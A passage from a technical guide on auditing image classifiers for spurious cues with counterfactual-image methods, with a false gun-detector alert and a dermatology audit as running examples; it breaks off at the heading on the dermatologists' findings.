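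DVCE found a clear case of a spurious cue. When Augustin and colleagues steered pictures towards "bee", flowers appeared but no bee, and the "bee" score rose anyway. Training pictures of bees often show flowers, most of them much larger than the insect. The effect occurred with all three classifiers, though not equally strongly. The evidence is a few example pictures, so we can't tell from it how many pictures of flowers the classifiers mislabel as "bee". The obvious next test for an auditor is to run the classifier on ordinary photographs of flowers without bees.

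Steering towards "tiger cat", a kind of striped domestic cat, produced the face of a tiger. The classifier learned this from wrong labels, because the training pictures for "tiger cat" include actual tigers, so the cause is different even though the problem looks the same. An auditor who sees an odd feature in a counterfactual image should check the training pictures, where possible, before calling it a spurious cue.

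DVCE took about five minutes for a batch of six images on one graphics processor. At that rate, 300 false positives would take roughly four hours. Faster diffusion methods such as FastDiME now exist. DVCE needs a diffusion model for the right kind of image and a robust classifier, which few organisations with security cameras will have. Some of its images were blurry, and it could fail if the original image did not resemble the chosen class.

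Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, removed the need for both the specialised diffusion model and the robust classifier. They use Stable Diffusion, a general model that makes pictures from text, in a mode that always turns the same starting noise and text into the same picture. This makes it possible to work backwards from the classifier's score to the noise and text that would change it. The procedure has four steps:

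1. A vision-language model describes the picture, for example "an image of a dog at the beach".
2. A program finds starting noise and settings that make Stable Diffusion reproduce the original.
3. It replaces the name of the object, so that the text becomes "an image of a cat at the beach".
4. It adjusts the noise and the numerical form of the text to maximise log p(k | x′) − d(x′, x).

The fourth step takes 20 rounds, and each round runs through all 20 denoising steps forwards and backwards. To avoid adversarial examples, the program averages the classifier's output over 16 randomly cropped, slightly noisy copies of the picture. In a user study, participants preferred the DiG-IN image in 59.5% of cases and the DVCE image in 18.1%.

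The third step causes trouble with false positives. The caption has to name the object the classifier reported, but a picture of a boy with a crisp packet contains no gun for Stable Diffusion to replace. The auditor would have to name the packet instead and replace it with, say, a phone. The auditor has then already decided where to look, and will learn little about other parts of the picture.

Diffusion autoencoders combine a code like the one in Latent Shift, which describes the content, with a diffusion model, which fills in realistic detail. In an ordinary code, changing one number can alter several things at once, such as the colour of a mole and the hair around it. Disentangled diffusion autoencoders, which researchers developed further in 2026, aim to give each attribute its own part of the code so that an auditor can change one at a time. In the Kenwood frame, this could separate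 the shine of the bag from the bend of the wrist. However, the separation depends on the training pictures. If every shiny object in them is in a bent hand, they don't show how one varies without the other.

### Editing named objects

An auditor who sees only the classifier's decisions can still test edits. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues) automates the choice of edits by comparing lists of the objects in each image. For an image in one class, it finds the image in the other class with the most similar list, then computes the smallest change that turns the first list into the second by inserting, deleting and substituting objects.

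The weight of each edit comes from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. Replacing one object with another has a weight equal to the length of the shortest path between their words, and inserting or deleting an object has a weight equal to the distance from its word to the top of the hierarchy. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the matching with the lowest total weight. If a flagged picture contains a student and a crisp packet, and the most similar rejected picture contains a student and a phone, the lowest-weight edit is probably to replace the packet with a phone.

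V-CECE then carries out the edits one at a time. Two image-recognition models outline the object, Stable Diffusion repaints that area, and the classifier labels the result. The process stops as soon as the classifier's decision changes, so the order of the edits matters because an early one can make later ones unnecessary. A vision-language model can choose the order based on the image, or the program can begin with the edits that score highest across the whole class, which are more likely to expose a general bias.

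Applying the full set of edits can't guarantee that the classifier changes its decision on the edited picture, although Spanos and colleagues write that it does. The edited picture contains the same kinds of object as a picture in the other class, but it is a different picture, and the classifier may respond to something on neither list. In their tests, two conventional image classifiers sorted street scenes by whether a car should stop or could move, and the edits flipped only 84.8% to 88.9% of the decisions. Picture quality also fell sharply as the edits accumulated. The researchers conclude that these classifiers do not reason with the same concepts as people, but poor repainting could account for some of the failures and perhaps some of the flips.

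The method's main advantage is that each edit has a name, such as "delete the bag", so an auditor can check it by eye and apply it to 200 other false positives. Its main weakness is that it can only find cues that are objects on the list. The list for a camera frame may include a hand, but it will not include the angle of the hand, the shine of the foil or the compression of the image. An auditor who already suspects one of these can skip the search and describe the edit in words to an image editor.

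### Swapping regions between real images

Real images can also supply the replacement parts. Goyal and colleagues' *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) takes the image under examination and a second image from the other class. The first layers of many classifiers turn a picture into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes one region, and the remaining layers compute the decision from the grid. The method replaces cells in the first grid with cells from the second:

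new grid = (1 − a) ∘ F(x) + a ∘ P F(y)

F(x) and F(y) are the grids of the two images. P rearranges the cells of the second grid in any order, a is 1 for the cells to replace and 0 for the others, and ∘ means cell-by-cell multiplication. The aim is to change the decision with as few replacements as possible. A simple search tries every pair of cells, keeps the swap that helps most and repeats until the decision flips. For two grids of 7 by 7 cells, the first round has 2,401 possible swaps, but testing each one requires running only the last layers of the classifier, so the search is fast.

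For a false gun alert, the second image could be a correctly rejected frame from the same camera. Replacing the cell with the bag with a cell with a phone might cancel the alert. The method needs no generator, but it requires access to the classifier's internal layers, and because it swaps cells in the grid, there may be no picture that matches the new grid. The cells also carry some information about their surroundings. The auditor should therefore paste the corresponding piece of the second image into the real frame and run the whole classifier on the edited frame. Swapping a few cells can't reveal a cue that covers the entire image, such as blur.

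### Working from the classifier's own pixel sets

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to generators in principle, because it is hard to tell whether a change in the picture comes from the classifier or the generator. Their method uses only the audited classifier and existing images. It starts by finding the smallest sets of pixels that keep the classifier's decision unchanged.

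A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier's decision stays the same when a program covers all the other pixels with a fixed value, usually black. The set is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A complete explanation also has to be necessary, meaning that covering only these pixels in the original picture changes the decision.

The difference matters when a picture contains two causes of an alert. Suppose a detector raises an alert whenever the bag or the bent hand is visible. The bag is sufficient, because the alert remains when everything else is blacked out, but it is not necessary, because the hand still triggers the alert when the bag is covered. The complete explanation contains both. If the detector instead required both to be visible, the sufficient set would already contain both, and covering either one would cancel the alert.

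Kelly and colleagues find these sets with a program called ReX. It divides the picture into four parts, covers them in every combination and records which combinations leave the classifier's decision unchanged. It then divides the important parts further and repeats the process from different random divisions. Pixels that often appear in the successful combinations get a high rank. Finally, it uses the ranking to assemble a sufficient set. ReX needs many queries but no gradients, so an auditor who receives only decisions can use it.

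To make a counterfactual image, the method takes a picture that the classifier calls healthy and proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the most similar picture among those that the classifier calls diseased.
2. It looks up the pixel set for the diseased picture, which ReX has computed in advance, and makes a sorted list of the different pixel values in it.
3. It places a small rectangle on the healthy picture, centred on the position of that pixel set.
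4. It moves each value inside the rectangle towards the nearest value on the list, a little further each time, and queries the classifier after each move.
5. If the picture has changed too much and the decision has not flipped, it starts again with a larger rectangle.
6. After a flip, it can smooth the edges of the altered area.

Smoothing changes the picture again, so the auditor should rerun the classifier on the smoothed image. The published algorithm omits this check.

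The list in the second step holds the diseased picture's pixel values but not their arrangement, so the method can transfer a tumour's brightness or colour but not its outline or texture. If a gun detector responds to the outline of a barrel, moving pixels towards the grey of a real gun may have little effect.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions that classifiers had judged negative. They compared it with GANterfactual, which uses a GAN, and MoPaDi, which uses a diffusion autoencoder. They counted a flip as a success only if the new image stayed within a given distance of the original on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference designed to match human perception. With complete explanations, their method flipped 85% of the brain scans within a distance of 0.25 and 67% of the skin pictures within 0.48, better than both generators at these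 distances. When they allowed larger changes to the skin pictures, the generators flipped more decisions, as did simply pasting in the pixel set, but some of the resulting images showed practically a different lesion.

They also measured how much the counterfactual images differed from one another. The GAN's images were far more alike than the originals, which suggests that it had learned one pattern that flipped the classifier's prediction and applied it to every image. This could mislead an auditor, because 200 nearly identical images look like strong evidence of a common cue even if the generator introduced it.

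These results support the claim that the method makes small changes, but the measure of success favours methods designed to make small changes. The tests can't show whether the images would lead an auditor to the right cue, because nobody knew in advance which cues the two classifiers relied on. Kelly and colleagues leave testing whether clinicians find the images useful to future work. Although the method has no generator, its results still depend on the choice of similar picture, covering value and rectangle shape.

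The tests also changed the classification from "healthy" to "diseased", while an audit of false positives has to change it from an alert to no alert. For this audit, the pixel sets may be more useful than the counterfactual images. Kelly and colleagues explain that the sets are less informative for negative decisions, because there is no tumour to locate. A false positive is a positive decision, so the auditor can run ReX on it directly.

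In the Kenwood frame, ReX would look for a small group of pixels that triggers an alert when the rest of the picture is black. Pixels on a wall behind the students would cast serious doubt on the explanation based on the bag, while pixels on the bag and the fingers would be as inconclusive as a heat map. Covering the complete explanation in the original frame cancels the alert by definition, so the covered frame is a crude removal test. But a black patch is not neutral, and in a hand it could look like a gun. The auditor should repeat the test with other covering values, such as the average colour of the frame.

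The second half of the method could also run in reverse. The auditor would move the pixels in the complete explanation towards their values in a similar frame that raised no alert, preferably one from the same camera a few seconds earlier, until the alert disappeared. Kelly and colleagues did not test this version.

### Methods that leave spurious cues alone

Some methods suppress the changes that this audit is meant to find. They are designed to turn a dog into a cat without changing the beach behind it. That is sensible for making a convincing picture of a cat, but if the beach caused the classifier's error, the counterfactual image has to change the beach.

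DiG-IN does this through its distance term:

d(x′, x) = w₁ ‖(1 − S₁) ∘ (z′ − z)‖² + w₂ ‖(1 − S₂) ∘ (x′ − x)‖²

Here z and z′ are the compressed forms of the two pictures, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and S₁ and S₂ are masks with values near 1 on the main object and near 0 elsewhere. The factor 1 − S removes the penalty for changing the object and keeps it for the background. If a classifier labeled a landbird at a lake as a waterbird because of the water, DiG-IN would tend to redraw the bird until its appearance outweighed the lake, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on the bird.

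The usual ways of judging these methods favor images that mainly change the object. In the DiG-IN user study, this was one criterion for a good image, and DiG-IN scored 89.1% on it against 73.8% for DVCE. Boreiko and colleagues also preferred q = 1.5 partly because it kept changes on the object. Their method discourages changes elsewhere but doesn't prevent them, which is why it could still find watermarks and cages.

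Causally guided adversarial steering, a 2025 method, deliberately avoids changing spurious features. V-CECE can exclude edits by giving them an infinite cost. If an operator excluded weather changes as impractical, the audit would not reveal that rain caused false alerts.

The same software can often change the background while leaving the object almost the same. In another experiment, Augustin and colleagues did this by inverting the DiG-IN mask, then lowered the activity of one classifier unit that seemed to respond to sand. In one photograph of a fiddler crab, the sand disappeared but the crab remained, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" fell from 0.93 to 0.04. They also created a false positive with a visible cause by raising a feature associated with the great white shark in a picture of a fireboat. The surface of the water changed and no shark appeared, but confidence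 in "great white shark" rose from 0.02 to 0.29, which made it the classifier's answer.

An auditor should read the distance term and the list of permitted edits before using a method. If there is a mask, it is safest to make each image twice, once changing only the object and once changing only the background. If both versions cancel the alert, each region contains something that affects the score.

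### Choosing a method

An auditor who can see only the classifier's decisions has two practical choices, pixel sets and named edits. They work well together, because the auditor can use a pixel set to find where to look and then a named edit to test what is there. An auditor with gradients has more choice, and should apply two methods with different restrictions to at least some of the false positives. A cue that appears with both methods is less likely to come from a generator.

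| Method | Access to the audited classifier | Cues it can show | Cost and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | Gradients | Unexpected cues anywhere in the picture | No generator to train; needs a robust classifier or stand-in |
| Latent Shift | Gradients, or thousands of score queries per image | Size, shape and brightness | One autoencoder serves several classifiers; small details can disappear |
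| Progressive Exaggeration | Gradients during training | Gradual cues common to many images | New training for each classifier; may miss rare cues |
| DVCE | Gradients | Objects and textures, including background | About five minutes for six images; needs a robust second classifier |
| DiG-IN | Gradients | Features of the main object; background if the auditor reverses the mask | No training but heavy computation; the normal mask hides background cues |
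| Disentangled diffusion autoencoder | Decisions are enough to test a known attribute | One attribute at a time | Expensive to train; attributes may not separate |
| V-CECE | Decisions | Objects with names | Needs object lists; repainting can damage the picture |
| Region swapping | Internal layers | Local cues found in real images | Fast; may not correspond to a real picture |
| Minimal pixel sets (ReX) | Decisions | The location of a cue | Many queries; depends on the covering value |
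| Pixel-value transfer (Kelly and colleagues) | Decisions | Brightness and colour in one area | No generator; loses outline and texture, and untested on false positives |

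## Checking the images before interpreting them

Suppose a generator turns the Kenwood frame into a picture that raises no alert. The bag has become a phone, the wrist is straighter and the wall behind the students is lighter. Any of these changes could have cancelled the alert, and an auditor who starts interpreting the picture now will probably choose the explanation they already suspected.

A feature may change in a counterfactual image because the audited classifier responds to it, because the generator makes the same change in every picture, such as lightening walls, or because the search altered it by accident while seeking a lower score. Kelly and colleagues avoid generators because these causes are hard to tell apart. Spanos and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion adding a blob that resembles a bus. If the decision changes, a viewer may conclude that the bus mattered,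 although the classifier may have reacted only to a shift in pixel values.

The risk is greater when the generator and the classifier were trained on the same images. If guns and bent wrists usually appeared together in those images, a generator that removes the gun may also straighten the wrist, even if the classifier ignores wrists. Spanos and colleagues chose an editor that had not been trained on the audited data so that it would not pick up its biases. A general-purpose generator has biases too, but they are less likely to match the classifier's.

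### Confirming the flip

The auditor should run the saved counterfactual image through the deployed classifier at the deployed threshold, because its score may have changed since the search. Some methods search with a stand-in classifier, and others smooth the image afterward. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and the image scores 0.58 during the search. If compression raises the score to 0.62, the image still triggers an alert and can't explain the false positive. The auditor should also report how many attempts failed, because the successes may mostly come from images that already scored close to the threshold.

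A counterfactual image that does flip the classifier's prediction can still mislead. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that existing methods focus on attractive images and small changes, and neglect what makes an explanation useful. They borrow three requirements from a 1993 paper on expert systems. Fidelity means the change is plausible and the classifier responds strongly to it, not through some local quirk. Understandability means only a few features change. Sufficiency means the method gives enough information to act on, which for images means several different counterfactuals.

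To measure fidelity, the researchers trained a second model to imitate the audited one, starting from different random weights, and counted how many of the flipped predictions also flipped in the second model. An adversarial pattern that depends on one model's exact weights should often fail on the other. In one test, a diffusion method called DiME flipped 88.5% of the images, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over, or about 11 of every 100 images attempted. The researchers' own method, SCE, flipped 94.0%, and all of its flips carried over. The measure may favour SCE somewhat, because SCE also uses an imitation of the audited classifier in its search.

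### Running the generator without steering

Next, the auditor passes the original image through the generator without asking for any change, which produces an unsteered copy. The classifier's score should hardly change. Suppose the original scores 0.70, the unsteered copy 0.62 and the counterfactual 0.57. The generator alone then accounts for 0.08 of the 0.13 drop, and the steering accounts for only 0.05. It is therefore better to compare the counterfactual with the unsteered copy than with the original. If the unsteered copy already scores below the threshold, the auditor counts that as a failure of the generator.

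This check has a basis in causal theory. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) turned three axioms about counterfactuals into measurements. They considered generators that take an image x, its current attributes a (such as a patient's age and sex) and the desired attributes a*, and produce a new image G(x, a, a*). With d as a measure of distance, the tests are:

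- composition: d(x, G(x, a, a)), because setting an attribute to its present value should change nothing
- reversibility: d(x, G(G(x, a, a*), a*, a)), because changing an attribute and changing it back should restore the original
- effectiveness: the distance between a* and the attributes that a separate predictor finds in G(x, a, a*)

Monteiro and colleagues also repeat the composition test on its own output. This reveals consistent errors that are too small to see after one pass. For example, a wall that gets slightly lighter each time may be obviously too bright after ten passes. A poor reversibility score is harder to interpret. If a generator removes a gun from a picture, the new picture no longer shows which gun it was, so even a good generator may put back a different one.

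Later work, including *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), still uses these measures. But *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a useless model that always returns the original image gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests stricter composition tests, such as making several changes one at a time and comparing the result with making them all at once. For example, an auditor could change the bag and then the wrist, and check that the image matches one in which the generator changed both together.

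All these tests compare pictures or attributes. An auditor also needs to compare the audited classifier's scores.

### Steering with a different classifier

The same generator and search should produce different edits when used with a different classifier. To test this, the auditor can substitute a copy of the audited classifier with random weights, or a classifier trained for an unrelated task, such as recognising rain. If the edits straighten wrists whichever classifier is used, the change comes from the generator or the search.

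Suppose reviewers who don't know which classifier steered each image find that the wrist straightens in 60 of 100 counterfactuals made with the gun detector. If it also straightens in 55 of 100 made with the rain classifier, the 60 are almost no evidence about the gun detector. If it straightens in only 5, the generator rarely makes this change without the gun detector steering it.

The classifier with random weights is the easier control to pass, because steering with it may produce only faint noise. That noise looks nothing like a straightened wrist, but it is little evidence of what the generator does when it makes visible changes. The random classifier's scores are also meaningless, so the auditor should match the size of the changes in the two sets of images instead of waiting for its decision to flip. If the generator was trained to work with one classifier, as in Progressive Exaggeration,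 the auditor has to train a second generator for the control.

This check would have helped explain the nearly identical images that Kelly and colleagues obtained from a GAN. They mainly blame the GAN, but add that a shortcut in the classifier may have contributed. These two explanations have opposite consequences for an audit, and they predict different results when an unrelated classifier steers the image generation.

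### Editing in both directions

The auditor makes two versions of each image, one with a lower score and one with a higher score. If the classifier relies on the bend of the wrist, the wrist should be straighter in the low-scoring version and more bent in the high-scoring one. If the wall gets lighter in both, the generator probably caused that change. Comparing the two versions with each other, as well as with the original, filters out most changes of this kind.

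An attribute can pass this check and still come from the generator if the generator changes several attributes together. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) found that training can cause this. Their generator could change the race, sex or pleural effusion status (whether fluid has built up around the lungs) shown in a chest X-ray, and they assumed that these three attributes were independent.

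The images were tested with attribute predictors, using AUC, the probability that a random image with an attribute scores higher than a random image without it. For disease, the AUC was 94.2% on real X-rays and 97.8% on X-rays in which the generator was meant to change only the patient's sex. The increase is a fault because it means the generator made the signs of health or disease more obvious than they are in the real images.

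The cause was a training step that used a predictor to check the generated images. If the predictor gave an X-ray with mild effusion a 65% probability of disease, training rewarded the generator for pushing that probability towards 100%, even when the requested change was to the patient's race. For attributes that should stay the same, Xia and colleagues changed the target to the predictor's original output, which is 65% in this example. The AUC for disease after a change of sex then fell to 94.5%, close to its value on real images.

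Before this fix, changing the disease raised the AUC for race from 93.8% to 97.3%. An auditor looking at such images could wrongly conclude that a disease classifier relies on race.

*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, by Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), traces the same fault in diffusion models to another cause. Many of these models predict the noise in an image twice at each step, once with a description of the desired attributes and once without, and then exaggerate the difference:

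prediction = without + ω × (with − without)

A weight ω above 1 strengthens every attribute in the description, including those that should not change. In one mammogram, a request to change breast density also increased the number of visible circular skin markers, the sort of object an auditor would report as a spurious cue.

Their remedy uses one weight for the attributes that should change and another for those that should not. When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, the unwanted change in AUC for other attributes was 0.6 percentage points, compared with 10.7 under ordinary guidance and 5.7 under the 2024 method, which had only partly solved the problem. The newer remedy also works only for labelled attributes. If nobody has recorded which mammograms contain skin markers, it cannot instruct the generator to preserve them.

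### Making several counterfactuals per image

A counterfactual image shows one way to cancel an alert. SCE looks for others by blocking the changes it has already made and searching again. It found two changes that lowered a smile classifier's score. One put heavy make-up over the smile, and the other added a dark outline around the face without changing the smile.

Rerunning a method with a different random seed is a weaker substitute. Bender and colleagues measured diversity as 1 minus the cosine similarity of two changes. The score is 0 when both changes alter the same attributes in the same proportions, and 1 when they have nothing in common. For smiles, SCE scored 0.73, compared with 0.19 to 0.42 for three other diffusion methods that relied on random seeds.

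If five counterfactuals of the Kenwood frame all altered the bag, the bag would be a good candidate for the cause of the false positive. If some altered the bag and others the wrist, the auditor should keep both as candidates. If the five changes were unrelated and none recurred in other false positives, that would suggest the search is finding arbitrary changes that happen to flip the classifier's prediction. Agreement among the images is only modest support for a candidate when they all come from the same generator.

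Competing explanations are easier to tell apart if each image changes in only one place. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* that scattered edits invite confirmation bias. In their example, an earlier method changed the classification of a bird from jay to bulbul by altering its head, its feathers, the branch and the copyright caption. A viewer who expects the classifier to use any one of these will find it changed in the image.

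Their method, RCSB, repaints a chosen region, guided by the classifier, and leaves every other pixel unchanged. The region can come from a saliency map, from a program that outlines a named object, or from the user drawing it by hand. For the bird, they made one counterfactual that changed only the head and another that changed only the body. In a picture of a cat, repainting either the paws or the snout alone with a tiger's colouring changed the classifier's answer to "tiger".

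Sobieski and colleagues say that such images allow causal conclusions about the classifier's reasoning. Because nothing outside the region changed, we can conclude that the region's new content caused the new decision, but not that its original content caused the original decision. They also tried regions with random shapes and positions, each covering 10% to 20% of the picture, and RCSB still flipped 87.6% to 96.9% of decisions, depending on the pair of animals. Some of these regions must have covered part of the animal, but the result suggests that a steered generator can often flip the decision by repainting almost any part of the picture.

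For a false gun alert, the generator might take a region that had nothing to do with the alert and paint in an object that strongly lowers the score. The auditor can check for this by filling the same region with ordinary background, without steering. If the alert remains, the new object lowered the score, and the old content probably wasn't keeping it above the threshold.

### Planting a cue

The most demanding check is to try the whole procedure on a classifier with a known flaw. Bender and colleagues added a mark resembling a copyright tag to the corner of face photographs, so that it usually appeared with the same label (smiling or not smiling). They trained a classifier on these photographs and made counterfactuals with four methods.

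A simulated user who knew the right answers used the counterfactuals to propose corrections to the training data, and the researchers retrained the classifier. They then measured the share of its errors that retraining removed on photographs without the misleading correlation. For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 94%, errors fall from 20% to 6%, a 70% reduction.

| Method | Images flipped | Flips that carried over to the second model | Errors removed by retraining |
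|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |

DiME flipped more than twice as many images as ACE but was far less useful for repairing the classifier. SCE also did best in a harder test with tissue samples, where all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, but it removed only 22.0% of the errors. Because the simulated user had perfect knowledge, we can't tell from these results whether a person would have noticed the cue.

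In another test, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square but had learned to use the brightness of the background. DiME flipped 31.9% of the images and scored zero on a measure of whether the changes followed the background, the planted cue. SCE flipped every image and removed 93.4% of the errors. With the same classifier and generator but without the part that smooths its search, SCE flipped only 2%. So a procedure can miss an obvious cue solely because of how it searches.

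An auditor of a gun detector could train four test classifiers on similar camera frames, planting a sticker as the cue in the first, a bent wrist in the second, blur in the third and nothing in the fourth. Because a classifier may ignore a planted cue, the auditor should first add each cue to some images and confirm that it raises the score of the classifier meant to learn it. People who don't know the cues should then make and read the counterfactuals. If they find the sticker and the wrist but miss the blur, the procedure can't rule out that the deployed detector relies on blur. If they report the sticker as a cue in the fourth classifier, the procedure is producing false findings.

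Researchers can also test the generator alone against a known answer. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, simulated brain scans of 2,002 people, each with and without a small deformation in one area. They asked two generators to add the deformation and compared the results with the correct images. If z is the correct change in the pixels and z̃ is the generator's change, their measures are:

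E = (z̃ · z) / ‖z‖² and A = √(‖z̃‖² − (E‖z‖)²)

E is the share of the intended change that the generator made, and A is the size of everything else it changed. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with z = (10, 0) and z̃ = (9, 12). The generator made 90% of the intended change (E = 0.9) but also made an unintended change of 12, larger than the intended change of 10.

One generator, HVAE, generally made the right change with few side effects, while the other, MACAW, was less accurate and altered more of the brain. Stanley and colleagues also ran the usual effectiveness test, in which a separate predictor looks for the deformation. The predictor found it in 98.0% of MACAW's images but only 83.9% of HVAE's, so this test would have led them to choose the worse generator. An auditor of a camera system could get real pairs for this comparison by photographing a volunteer in the same spot, first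 with a bag and then empty-handed.

### Realistic images and faithful ones

Papers on counterfactual images often report FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower values mean more realistic images. The calculation does not involve the audited classifier, so a generator can score well even if its images reveal nothing about that classifier. Bender and colleagues argue that a poor image that correctly shows which features the classifier uses is more valuable than a beautiful one that doesn't.

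In RCSB's experiments on exchanging cheetahs and cougars, FID was 17.2 with small regions chosen from a saliency map and a better 9.0 with random regions covering 10% to 20% of the picture. Sobieski and colleagues say this is largely because random regions often miss the pixels that matter most to the classifier, so the method leaves much of the region unchanged. FID therefore improved when the edits were aimed at parts of the image that were less important to the classifier.

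Kelly and colleagues go further and say that an audit doesn't need realistic images. If a small change that no doctor would recognise as disease makes a classifier report disease, the audit has succeeded. This seems to conflict with the requirement that a counterfactual look like an image the classifier could receive in use. Whether an unrealistic image is good evidence depends on whether its lack of realism could have changed the classifier's output.

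Suppose an auditor pastes a plain grey rectangle over the bag in the Kenwood frame and the alert disappears. The picture is unrealistic, but if the alert remains when the same rectangle covers the wall or another student's sleeve, the auditor has good evidence that something under the first rectangle mattered. The evidence would be stronger if a staged photograph with an empty hand also raised no alert. If the edit had instead blurred the whole frame and distorted its colours, the alert might have disappeared for many reasons, including that the classifier had never been trained on such images.

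An unrealistic image can show that the classifier responds to a feature, but not how often that feature causes false positives in use. For example, a bright green wrist that cancels an alert would show a sensitivity to colour, but it would explain few of a school's alerts because real wrists aren't bright green.

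## Reading the images and naming suspected cues

After these checks, the auditor has a few hundred pairs of pictures but no list of cues. Someone has to look at each pair, describe what differs and count how often each difference recurs. This reading needs rules because a reader who knows which version raised the alert may settle on a theory after ten pairs and then interpret later pairs to fit it.

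### An audit of five skin-lesion classifiers

The most detailed example comes from DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a preprint of May 2023. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), appeared in Nature Biomedical Engineering that December. The researchers audited five systems that judge whether a skin lesion is malignant:

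- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, with the same training data
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe
- Scanoma, a smartphone app
- Smart Skin Cancer Detection, another smartphone app
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller imitation of the classifier that won a 2020 competition

The developers of some other systems refused to share their weights. The researchers extracted the two apps' models from their Android installation files, rebuilt them in different software, and compared the scores on 1,000 images. The correlation with the original was 0.99 for Scanoma and 0.96 for ModelDerm. That is close enough for studying general behaviour, but an auditor should recheck each false positive on the original system, because an image near the threshold may raise an alert in only one of the two versions.

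The task was to distinguish melanomas from lesions that resemble them, such as harmless moles. The researchers used 20,260 dermoscopic images (taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin) and 889 clinical images (ordinary photographs). Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed the diagnosis for 13,072 of the dermoscopic images. The clinical labels were less reliable, which would be a serious problem in an audit of false positives but mattered little for an audit of what changes the classifier's score.

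### Ten generators and a red dot

DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate generator for each classifier and each set of images, ten in all. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. They used a modified form of Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, in which a second network scores the generated images for realism.

In the original method, the second network compares each generated image with real images that received a similar score from the classifier. Suppose most real images with high melanoma scores include a ruler. A generated image with a high score and no ruler would stand out among them, so training would reward the generator for drawing a ruler, even if rulers had no effect on the classifier's score. DeGrave and colleagues changed the second network to compare generated images with real images of any score, which removes this reward.

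To test the change, they trained a classifier on images without added marks, then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image in the generators' training data. Nothing in the classifier's training linked the dot to melanoma. The original kind of generator still altered the dot, while the modified generator left it unchanged.

The researchers conclude that every attribute that differs between their paired images matters to the classifier. The red dot is weak support for this broad claim because it has no natural connection to anything else in the picture. The colours of a lesion and the surrounding skin vary together in real photographs, so a generator that darkens a lesion may also have to darken the skin to keep the picture realistic. The researchers admit that their generators may mix attributes with different physical causes. In the revised account in DeGrave's 2024 dissertation,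 the wording is more cautious, and the images are often said to have "suggested" a dependence that the preprint asserted.

They also changed the generator's design because the original failed to reproduce fine hairs. Without that change, the audit could hardly have identified hair as a cue.

### Screening and blinded reading

The generators made two versions of each picture, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. The researchers checked that the two versions were on opposite sides of the threshold. Two dermatologists then looked for visible defects, and either could exclude an image. A picture stayed in the audit only if its versions passed for all five classifiers. The final sample had 92 clinical and 100 dermoscopic pictures, giving 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

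Using the same pictures for every classifier makes the comparison fair, but it means discarding any picture on which even one generator failed. If a generator failed mostly on hairy skin, the sample would contain too few pictures of hairy skin, so an auditor should check what the discarded pictures have in common.

Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, read the pairs independently. Both had co-written the paper, so it was especially important to hide the expected answer from them. The software put the benign version on the left or right at random and shuffled the pictures and the classifiers. For each pair, the readers chose the version that looked more like melanoma, then listed every difference they saw and its direction, for example "more hair in A than in B".

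At first the readers described the differences in their own words. After each reader had read 100 pairs, the researchers grouped the descriptions with the readers' help, so that "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" became one attribute. From then on, the readers could select attributes from this list or type new ones. A fixed list from the start would have limited the audit to cues somebody had already thought of, while free text throughout would have been slow to write and hard to count. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so 960 pairs would take each reader about 24 hours.

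Even with the labels hidden, a dermatologist could often guess which version was which because the malignant one usually had a darker lesion, and the guess may have influenced what else they noticed. Readers of gun alerts would have the same problem whenever one version contained something that looked like a gun. It helps to ask them "What differs?" rather than a leading question such as "Is the hand different?"

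### Counting the differences

For each classifier c, attribute a and direction d, the researchers calculated:

score(c, a, d) = (1 / (|E| × |I|)) × Σₑ Σᵢ s(e, c, a, d, i)

E is the set of readers and I is the set of images. s is 1 if reader e recorded that attribute a differed in direction d in image i, and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of all readings in which the reader recorded the difference. An attribute received an overall direction only if one direction was more than twice as common as the other.

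For example, two readers and 100 images give 200 readings. If 60 readings mention more hair in the benign version and 20 mention more hair in the malignant version, the scores are 30% and 10%, and hair's overall direction is benign. If the counts were 60 and 40, hair would have no overall direction, but it could still matter by raising the classifier's score in some pictures and lowering it in others.

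An attribute's score depends not only on how strongly it affects the classifier but also on how many pictures could show it, how readily the generator changes it and how easily people notice it, so a high score does not necessarily mean a strong effect. A faint tint that greatly changes the classifier's output may get fewer mentions than an obvious dark patch. According to DeGrave, the two readers typically agreed on whether an attribute had an effect and in which direction, but they did not record it equally often. The ranking is useful for deciding which cues to test first, and an auditor should publish each reader's counts separately.

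### What the dermatologists found

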